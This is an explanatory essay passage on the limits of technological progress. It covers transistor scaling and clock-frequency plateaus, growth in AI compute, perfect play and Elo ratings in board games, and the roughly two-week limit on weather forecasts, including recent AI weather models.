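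Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out at IBM what happens when engineers shrink a transistor by a factor *k*:

1. Every length falls to 1/k of its old value, including the thickness of the insulating layers. The transistor's area therefore falls to 1/k².
2. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it falls to 1/k.
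3. The designers also cut the voltage to 1/k. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same, so it still works properly.
4. The smaller transistor switches *k* times as fast, so the frequency can rise to kf.

The new power per transistor is

P′ = (C/k)(V/k)²(kf) = CV²f/k²

Each transistor uses 1/k² of the old power and area, so power per unit area stays the same. With k = 1.4, a typical step from one generation to the next, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 40 percent faster and gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors with k = 5, and the measured voltages and currents were close to the predictions.

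Leakage did not follow the rule. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and lowering its threshold voltage, at which it turns on, by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by at least ten at room temperature, however small the transistor is. The 1974 paper already noted that this behaviour "does not scale as desired". Designers can't keep the threshold fixed and lower only the supply voltage, because a transistor switches slowly when the two are close together. Leakage mattered little while chips ran at several volts, but by the early 2000s they ran at little more than one volt, and leakage had become a large part of their power use.

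So the voltage stopped falling. With *V* fixed and everything else as before,

P′ = (C/k)V²(kf) = CV²f

Each transistor now uses as much power as the larger one it replaced, but *k*² times as many fit into the same area. With *k* = 1.4, power per unit area roughly doubles in each generation (1.4² = 1.96).

Gelsinger's comparison with the Sun was a fair calculation. The fastest Pentium 4 gave off about 115 watts from a chip of about 1.1 square centimetres, or roughly 100 watts per square centimetre. The Sun's surface gives off about 6,300 watts per square centimetre. If power density doubled with each two-year generation, chips would reach the Sun's level after six doublings, which would take twelve years and end in 2016.

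Processors can run faster than they usually do. Enthusiasts have pushed some past 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, and processors use far more energy than the minimum that physics requires for computation. Clock frequencies plateaued because of the cost of removing heat, much as the cost of overcoming drag limited the speed of airliners.

### What replaced higher frequency

Each generation of chips still had more transistors, and Intel began using them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A higher frequency usually needs a higher voltage too, so by the power formula, power rises roughly with the cube of frequency. Two cores running at 80 percent of the original frequency and voltage therefore use 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed, and together they can do up to 1.6 times the work.

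The alternative was to build one larger core. Gelsinger cites a rule of thumb from his colleague Fred Pollack that a core with twice the area gives only about 1.4 times the performance. Two cores that share that doubled area can nearly double performance if the work can be divided between them. Raising the frequency was also becoming less useful because memory speed had not kept up. By 2001 a processor could have carried out hundreds of instructions in the time it spent waiting for one read from main memory.

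Adding cores didn't remove the heat problem. Even if designers hold both frequency and voltage fixed, power per unit area rises by a factor of *k*, or 40 percent, in each generation. *Power challenges may end the multicore era* predicted that within three generations chips might have to keep up to half their area, called dark silicon, switched off at any time. Core counts have kept rising since, but the prediction explains why designers turned to circuits that do more calculation for the same energy.

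Graphics processors (GPUs) were the most important of these. Engineers designed them to compute millions of pixels at once, so they have thousands of simple arithmetic units and much less of the circuitry that a general-purpose processor uses to speed up a single sequence of instructions. GPUs suit neural networks very well because most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the hardware can calculate each entry in the result without waiting for the others.

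AI also works with less precise arithmetic. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers needs only about a quarter of the area of one for 32-bit numbers, and the chip has half as much data to move. Designers also built circuits that only multiply tables of numbers. Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks that the company began using in 2015, passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next, which avoids many slow memory accesses.

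The Pentium 4 of 2004 had a peak speed of about 15 billion calculations a second, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion, according to their manufacturers.

| Change from the Pentium 4 to the H100 | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Clock frequency, from 3.8 to 1.98 GHz | 0.52 |
| 32-bit calculations per cycle, from 4 to 33,792 | 8,448 |
| Special circuits for multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers | 14.8 |
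| All three together | about 65,000 |

The H100 runs at about half the Pentium 4's clock frequency. It uses six times the power but does about ten thousand times as many calculations for each unit of energy.

### Amdahl's law

A higher frequency speeds up every part of a program, but more processors only speed up the parts that can run side by side. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and it limits how far parallel hardware can replace frequency. If a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

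S = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 95 of those minutes can run in parallel. Ten processors need 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 minutes, which is 6.9 times as fast. A hundred need 5.95 minutes (16.8 times as fast), and a thousand need 5.095 minutes (19.6 times as fast). No number of processors can make the job more than 20 times as fast, because the other 5 minutes of work can't run in parallel.

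Much ordinary software has a larger sequential part than this, so extra cores sped up a word processor less than higher clock frequencies had. AI also has sequential parts. Training adjusts a network over many steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so step 1,000 cannot run until step 999 has finished, however many chips are used.

AI developers have mostly avoided the limit by using extra chips to train larger networks on more data. They gain much less when they use the chips to finish the same training run sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to attempt larger problems. If the parallel part of the example grows from 95 to 9,500 minutes and the sequential part stays at 5, a hundred processors finish in 100 minutes what would take one processor 9,505, which is about 95 times as fast.

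### Growth of AI computing power

From 2004 to 2024, the highest clock frequency of processors on sale rose by about 2.5 percent a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown by about 150 percent a year.

Growth was faster in 2023, when sales multiplied roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The data are not yet enough to distinguish steady exponential growth from the early part of an S-curve.

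Total installed AI computing power passed 15 million H100 equivalents in data published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In theoretical peak performance, that equals about a trillion Pentium 4s.

Better chips account for only part of this growth, most of which came from higher spending. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying them has doubled every 13, according to Epoch AI. Performance grew about 2.5-fold a year and the cost grew about 1.9-fold, so each dollar bought only about a third more computing power than it had a year earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems with more than 100,000 chips that use as much power as a medium-sized city.

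### Cegłowski's prediction that computing would level off

In *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers that he posted on his website, Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski argued that computing was about to repeat the history of aviation. He thought that computing, like air travel, had reached barriers that were not worth crossing. He said that devices were becoming "good enough" and that the industry was in denial that "the exponential sleigh ride is over".

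He was right about frequency. Intel had dropped a planned 7 GHz chip because of its heat and turned to multiple cores, which programmers found hard to use. Twelve years later, frequency has barely risen. He was also right that data transfer speeds improve more slowly than processing speeds, and AI chip designers now put much of their effort into faster memory and faster links between chips. His suggestion that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor if it wanted to looks doubtful, since no one has reached even 10 GHz, including with liquid helium cooling.

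His larger claim about exponential growth was wrong. The computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate it grew more than a millionfold in the ten years after the talk.

Cegłowski mainly misjudged demand. He wrote that the industry was turning away from very high performance "because most people don't need it", which was reasonable for phones and office computers. But a few companies can buy enormous amounts of computing power whether or not most people need it. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

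He also told his audience that serious AI researchers would describe progress as "slow and linear", and that the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons. These claims have held up worse than his others. In the same Epoch AI series, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged the use of AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August 2026. There was evidence against him even in 2014, because a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. The new use for parallel chips therefore already existed when he spoke.

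His forecast that the internet of 2060 will look recognisably like that of 2014 still has decades to run.

### When a substitute is available

Airliner speeds and processor clock frequencies both levelled off because raising them further took too much energy. Adding a second processor can still cut the time for a suitable job almost in half, whereas adding a second airliner carries more passengers without getting any of them there sooner. Forecasters who extrapolate from one component, as Cegłowski did from clock frequency, need to know whether the system's performance depends on that component alone.

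A forecast that depends on a substitute also deserves more confidence if engineers have already built the substitute than if nobody has invented it yet. In 2001 Gelsinger proposed multiple processors and special-purpose circuits, and IBM was already putting two processors on one chip. Stine, by contrast, could not name the propulsion system that his speed curve required.

The substitutes for faster clocks also have ceilings. AI chips have halved the size of the numbers they use three times, from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings are possible, which would reach a single bit. Spending also can't grow faster than income indefinitely. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

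Limited electricity will force growth in AI computing power to slow within roughly seven or eight years, unless chips become more efficient much faster than they have so far. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, according to the same page. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while the power capacity of its data centres tripled each year, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If the world's AI capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year with the same gain in efficiency, its electricity use will grow about 1.9-fold a year. Within seven or eight years, AI would go from using 20 or 30 gigawatts to needing as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

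## Board games: improvement toward perfect play

Extra computing power can improve a system only as far as the task allows. Mathematicians can prove that a board game such as chess has a ceiling, called perfect play. The best human players are well below it in chess and Go, and computers' improvement did not slow down as they passed those players.

### Why perfect play exists

Chess, Go and checkers are finite games of perfect information. Both players see the whole position, chance plays no part, and every game ends after a limited number of moves. Any such game has a definite result under best play, which follows from working backward from the end:

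1. The rules make every finished position a win, a draw or a loss.
2. In a position one move from the end, the player to move picks the best result on offer. The position is a win if some move wins, a draw if the best move draws, and a loss otherwise.
3. The same rule then settles the positions two moves from the end, then three, and so on back to the start.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published an early version of this argument, for chess, in 1913. A perfect player always chooses a move that preserves the best result available to it, so no opponent can force a worse one.

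Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions, so a computer can instantly label each one a win, draw or loss with perfect play. The starting position is a draw. If the first player opens in a corner, the second player must reply in the centre to draw, because the other seven replies lose.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) proved that the game ends in a draw if both players play perfectly, after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. One set of programs labelled every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and another searched forward from the start until it reached those positions. To prove that a player can draw, the search needs only one good move for that player at each turn, along with every possible reply. The proof took only about 10^14 calculations, or one for every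 five million positions, although Science News reported that the program examined every possible position.

The best human checkers player was already close to the ceiling. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Chinook became world champion in 1994 only because Tinsley fell ill and withdrew after six draws. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Schaeffer had left human players "in the dust" long before the proof. But even a perfect program could have done little more than draw with Tinsley.

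### How far programs have passed people

Chess has more than 10^44 positions, and nobody has solved it. Strength in chess therefore has to come from results between players, which the Elo rating system turns into numbers. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

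Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The program Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 in May on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs. Taken at face value, the 988-point gap means Carlsen could expect about one draw in 150 games and no wins. The gap is only approximate because Elo ratings are relative to the pool of players, and CCRL's programs play each other, not people.

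The gap in Go is probably at least as large. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a rating of 5135 for AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, and 3800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. With that rating difference, Shin would win about one game in 2,200. However, a program with a high average rating can still have weaknesses. Researchers later found that KataGo, another superhuman Go program, lost most games against an odd encircling strategy that a good amateur could learn.

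Human level was not a natural stopping point in chess or Go. Chess programs gained an average of 38 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues, and they kept gaining after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Human chess players are limited by how many positions they can examine and how many games they can play in a lifetime, and neither limit comes from the rules of chess. Forecasters could still easily misjudge when programs would pass people. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more in Go, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later.

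### How draws hide the ceiling

Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play, and its rating is a poor guide. Suppose that chess is a draw, as most experts believe, and that an engine (a chess program) draws 95 percent of its games against a perfect player and loses the other 5 percent. Its score is 0.95 × 1/2 = 0.475. Turning the Elo formula round gives the difference in rating:

d = 400 log₁₀(0.475/0.525) ≈ −17

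The engine makes a losing mistake in one game in twenty, yet its rating is only 17 points below that of perfect play. The same calculation gives the following gaps for other engines.

| Games lost to a perfect player (the rest drawn) | Score | Rating gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 191 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 70 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 35 |
| 5% | 0.475 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.495 | 3.5 |

An engine that reduces its loss rate from 10 percent to 5 percent gains about 17 Elo points, but reducing it from 2 percent to 1 percent gains only 3.5. That smaller gain is within CCRL's margin of error for Stockfish 17.1, which is 10 points either way after more than 3,000 games.

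Draws become more common as chess engines improve. On CCRL's list, engines rated near 2500 draw about a quarter of their games, those near 3330 draw half, and most of those above 3700 draw between 75 and 90 percent. The top 35 engines are within 91 points of each other. Engines approaching a ceiling would produce these results, but engines with the same weaknesses would also draw often, because neither would exploit the other's mistakes.

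Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines. The 33rd world championship, which began in 2022, produced 126 draws and no decisive game, according to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*. If every game is a draw, all the players get the same rating, whether or not they play perfectly.

The amount of compression depends on the game. In Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before play, the engine Reckless 0.9.0 is rated 418 points above another engine, pawn 4.0 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). In ordinary chess, the same versions are 211 points apart. This is most likely because unfamiliar starting positions produce fewer draws.

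Some testers leave draws out altogether, a method discussed in the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*. If an engine wins 8 games, draws 90 and loses 2, the ordinary formula puts it 21 points ahead. Counting only the ten decisive games puts it 241 points ahead. The gap grows only because the scale has changed, as with Hutter's rescaled chess scores.

A better test for remaining mistakes is to play the same opening twice, with the engines swapping colours. A perfect player could never lose such a pair of games, because if the opening gave its opponent an advantage in one game, the perfect player would have the same advantage in the other. Stockfish (2026) announced in September that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points against version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. So version 18 did not play perfectly, at least at the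 speed of those tests. Version 18 had gained 28 points over version 17.1 in one tester's fast games (*Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*).

### Hex, where the ceiling is known

Researchers who have a perfect opponent can directly measure how far a program falls below the ceiling. Jones (2021) did this for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins, with no draws possible. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones set its rating at zero and measured how far below it other programs fell. Because the first player can always force a win, each program in a pair moved first in half of their games.

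Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search through possible continuations then finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and training adjusts the network to match them. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each one play 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board size.

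With very little computing power, the networks played no better than random. Beyond a certain point, the best of them gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training, and this rate was the same on every board. Their strength then levelled off at zero Elo, the level of MoHex. A straight line that stops abruptly at the ceiling fitted the results as well as a smooth S-curve, so someone who saw only the rising part would have had little warning of the ceiling.

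Individual networks also plateaued, the small ones below perfect play. A larger network could go further, so those lower plateaus came from the method rather than from the game, which limits improvement only at perfect play.

The computing power needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. A 9 × 9 board therefore needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board, though it still took less than three hours on one graphics card. Results from small boards predicted those from larger ones well. At the same rate, an 11 × 11 board, a common size for human players, would need 49 times as much as a 9 × 9 board. But MoHex cannot play perfectly at that size, so Jones could not have checked whether a network had reached the ceiling.

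Jones also compared the computing power used in training with that used during play. In the main experiment each network searched 64 positions before moving, and Jones varied this number from 1 to 512. Ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. Jones had thought search needed much less computing power than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones later settled on the explanation that search has to improve only one move, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet.

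A network with twice as much training as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with *n* numbers beats one with *m* with probability n/(n + m), which is 2/3 when *n* is twice *m*. In Elo terms the lead is 400 log₁₀(n/m), or 400 points for every tenfold advantage in computing power, not far from the 500 in Hex.

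Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence, but the contest shows how ratings can be misleading. If all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a player's best number approaches 1 but never passes it. The player's rating still rises without limit because it depends on who wins, not on how good the winning number is. In Hex, however, ratings stop rising because the game has finitely many positions and a network eventually stops making mistakes that lose games.

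*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work by Neumann and Gros on Connect Four and Pentago, in which playing strength also rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power, and with network size. Developers could use such curves to choose the best network size for a given budget before training.

### What more computing power buys

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relationship in the history of real systems. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. Besides weather forecasting, they found:

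| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Predicting protein structures | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In each field, performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. At the rate found for chess, gaining 100 Elo points takes 2.6 times as much computing power, and gaining 1,000 takes about 13,600 times as much. Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress will slow if computing power stops getting cheaper. The philosopher David Thorstad uses such findings to argue against runaway self-improvement in AI.

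The percentages do not show how much of the progress computing power caused. Algorithms improved over the same decades as computers, and fitting a line attributes to computing power any gain that happened alongside it. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. This suggests that algorithms account for more than the remaining 12 percent. As evidence that computing power does cause improvement, Thompson and colleagues cite experiments in which the same system did better when engineers gave it more computing time. Jones's experiments support this too, since Jones varied computing power deliberately.

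Whether growth looks linear also depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, leaving draws aside. In the chess result, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by about four. This sounds much less like stagnation than "linear growth from exponential input", but both descriptions are equally valid, and the computing power needed to beat a given opponent is the same in both.

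Two of the trends must eventually level off, because protein structure scores cannot exceed 100 and an oil company cannot succeed with more than 100 percent of its wells. The protein trend is also based on only five systems.

The cost of the computers used to play chess also peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, then fell because few people would pay for a supercomputer once the champion had lost. Programs running on cheaper machines still went on to gain several hundred Elo points. Airliner manufacturers had no comparable way to raise speed while cutting costs.

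### How games differ from open-ended work

Chess has fixed rules and a clear outcome, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from a correct result every time. Someone who runs a company or plans a research programme gets slow and partial feedback, and experts may disagree for years about whether a decision was good. An AI system that learned only from the results of its own decisions would get far less information from such work. Mathematics is closer to a game because a computer can check a formal proof, although no rule determines which theorems are worth proving.

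Open-ended work may also lack this kind of ceiling. Perfect play exists because a game has a finite set of positions and its rules determine the value of each. Nobody could list every question in science, where answering one often raises several more.

Chess and Go are good evidence for Harris's claim that humans do not stand at the peak, but only for tasks like them. Checkers is a counterexample, because Tinsley was so close to perfect play that no machine could have beaten him by much. Some ordinary tasks are probably like checkers. A careful typist who transcribes a clear recording makes almost no errors, so a machine can be faster and cheaper but hardly more accurate.

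## Weather forecasting: a limit set by chaos

Weather forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast today is roughly as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Most meteorologists still expect the range to stop growing at about two weeks, however good instruments and computers become, because small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. The evidence for this limit comes from physical theory and computer experiments. It has not been proved mathematically, as the ceiling in a board game has, and researchers still disagree about how high it is.

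### How weather services score a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, scores them with the anomaly correlation coefficient. At each point on a map, let *f* be the forecast value, *o* the value that occurred and *c* the average for that place and time of year. The score is

ACC = Σ(f − c)(o − c) / √(Σ(f − c)² × Σ(o − c)²)

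A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast unrelated to the weather scores about 0. If *c* were not subtracted, the correlation could be misleadingly high, because even a worthless forecast gets the difference between summer and winter right (ECMWF, 2015).

If the forecast varies as much as real weather does, its mean squared error is 2(1 − ACC) times the natural variance of the weather. At an ACC of 0.8 the error is 40 percent of that variance, and at 0.6 it is 80 percent. At 0.5 the forecast is no better than using the average for the date. Meteorologists usually treat 0.6 as the end of the useful range. ECMWF uses a stricter threshold in one of its main published scores, which counts the days until the ACC drops to 0.8.

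ECMWF's five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere scored below 0.7 in the early 1980s and about 0.9 by the mid-2010s. O'Reilly et al. put the gain at around one day per decade and link it to better models and observations. Progress has not obviously slowed. The year after an upgrade in late 2024 brought the largest improvement in over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

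### Lorenz's argument for a finite range

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz is best known for a 1963 model of chaos, in which two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially. If errors double every *T* days, an error of size δ grows to a size Δ that ruins the forecast after

t = T log₂(Δ/δ)

days. Halving the starting error always buys another *T* days. Chaos of this kind makes long forecasts expensive, but it sets no ceiling on their range.

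In 1969 Lorenz made a stronger argument, that in some fluids two states that differ by a tiny error become as different as two states picked at random, and that shrinking the error cannot delay this beyond a fixed time. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, explains that the 1963 model could not show this because its equations do not describe how motions of different sizes interact. Lorenz's famous 1972 talk about a butterfly was an informal account of the 1969 result.

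A simplified version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Air moves in eddies of every size, from weather systems thousands of kilometres across down to small gusts. No network of instruments can measure the smallest ones, so every forecast starts with errors there.
2. An error in eddies of one size spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large after about one turnover time, which is roughly how long the eddy takes to go round once. The error then spreads to the next size up.
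3. Smaller eddies turn over faster. In ordinary turbulence the wind speed in an eddy of size *L* is proportional to L^(1/3), so the turnover time, size divided by speed, is proportional to L^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.
4. The range of the forecast is the sum of these times, from the smallest eddies measured up to the largest. If the largest take a time τ, the sum is τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ...), which converges, like the halving sum, to τ/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7τ.

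An eddy 5,000 km across with winds of 12 metres a second takes about five days to turn over, so the limit on weather forecasts is about 13.5 days.

| Smallest eddies measured | Range of the forecast (days) |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 km | 5.0 |
| 2,500 km | 8.1 |
| 625 km | 11.4 |
| 78 km | 13.0 |
| 10 km | 13.4 |
| All eddies, however small | 13.5 |

Reducing the size of the smallest measured eddies from 5,000 km to 2,500 km extends the forecast range by about three days. Once instruments capture everything down to 78 km, measuring all the smaller eddies perfectly would add only half a day.

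This calculation gets close to two weeks partly by luck, because the factor of 0.63 applies only to eddies smaller than a few hundred kilometres. Among larger eddies, energy falls more steeply as size decreases, and the turnover time hardly changes from one size to the next. If that steeper pattern continued down to the smallest eddies, each halving would add the same amount of time and the forecast range would have no limit. Lorenz's model applied the shallower pattern to large weather systems while using an equation for two-dimensional flow, and the abstract of *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* calls that combination the primary objection to the model. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the general theory guarantees that predictability will eventually decay but "says nothing about the rate of decay".

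The two-week figure is older than the 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. Later models put the limit slightly higher. In a 2019 study, cutting the error in the starting data to a tenth of its current size extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other experiments, errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

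Meteorologists therefore predicted this ceiling decades before their forecasts approached it. Today's forecasts are useful for about ten days, and at a gain of one day per decade, they would take another fifty years to reach fifteen.

### AI forecasts in 2026

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of motion for each. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about forty years of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. For longer forecasts, the model uses each prediction as its next input.

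Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on these global data and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) reports tests of the model on storms from 2023 to 2025. For the 2023 and 2024 storms, its five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting states. The ensemble's error reached 230 km after 3.75 days, so the AI model gave about 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that had previously taken about a decade.

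In 2025 the model "slightly outperformed" the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead and matched them on intensity for three Category 5 hurricanes, according to Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026), which reports the Center's own evaluation. Its lead on tracks grew in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the Center's, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

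This comparison does not fully separate AI from people, because the Center's forecasters consult the DeepMind model along with many others. They also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts from shifting every few hours, because officials use them to order evacuations. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, the DeepMind model had the smaller average error, but the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

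A five-day forecast is well within the two-week limit, so none of these results test Lorenz's argument. They do show how much room for improvement remained below that limit. At the old rate of one day per decade, the same gain would have taken until the 2030s.

### A search for skill beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. They looked for a starting state, close to the measured one, that would let GraphCast forecast accurately for a month. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how much each starting value had contributed to the error, and adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it. They repeated this up to 100 times for the first two days, then extended the period three days at a time.

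They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and fitted each forecast to the next 14 days. The average error at day ten fell by 86 percent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 percent. For 61 of these starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days and used more precise arithmetic. In those forecasts, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit.

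Nobody can make such a forecast in advance, because the method requires knowing the weather it predicts. Vonich and Hakim offer the result as proof that good starting states exist. They argue that if small errors wiped out all information within two weeks, no starting state should give a good four-week forecast. But the adjustments might instead compensate for GraphCast's faults. To check, they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Its error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Much of the gain was therefore specific to GraphCast.

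Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case further. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting state. A good fit therefore can't show that the new starting state is closer to the truth. Allowing a separate correction for each day raised the reduction to 87 percent, but it also raised the risk of overfitting, in which a model matches one stretch of weather without capturing anything general. Vonich and Hakim now say these findings make their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

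### The missing growth of small errors

GraphCast also lacks the process that Lorenz's argument depends on. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow fastest at first. When Vonich and Hakim added small errors to GraphCast's starting data, the errors shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. They suggest that this behavior may be realistic, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems.

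Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues give a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026): the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the networks never learn how errors in those motions grow. They tested this on an artificial weather system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables about seven times better than networks trained on all the data. But errors grew quickly only in networks trained on nearly complete data.

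The four published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. Forecasts from the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed above a correlation of 0.6 for 9.3 days. The one-hour version stayed above that level for 2.0 days, and its small errors grew much faster. Some of that drop may have a simpler cause, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one.

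Newer models that produce many alternative forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them and concluded that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of errors. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single starting date and because, at a scale of about 400 km, only NeuralGCM started with errors small enough to leave room for fast growth.

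A model whose errors grow too slowly will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, so GraphCast's month-long fits do not overturn the two-week limit. The limit is still uncertain, because the evidence that errors grow quickly comes largely from physics-based models, which also have faults.

The limit also applies only to day-by-day weather. Slower changes, such as those driven by ocean temperatures, remain partly predictable for longer. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only these slow components. It roughly matched ECMWF's ensemble overall and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. Such a model might predict that a region will probably have a wet fortnight, but not whether it will rain on a particular day.

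### Forecasting world events

Human affairs may have a similar limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess. They argue that tasks such as forecasting elections are different because even the best possible predictor would still make many errors, a property called high irreducible error. They think skilled people are already close to that limit and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, especially when those people work in teams with software to help. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

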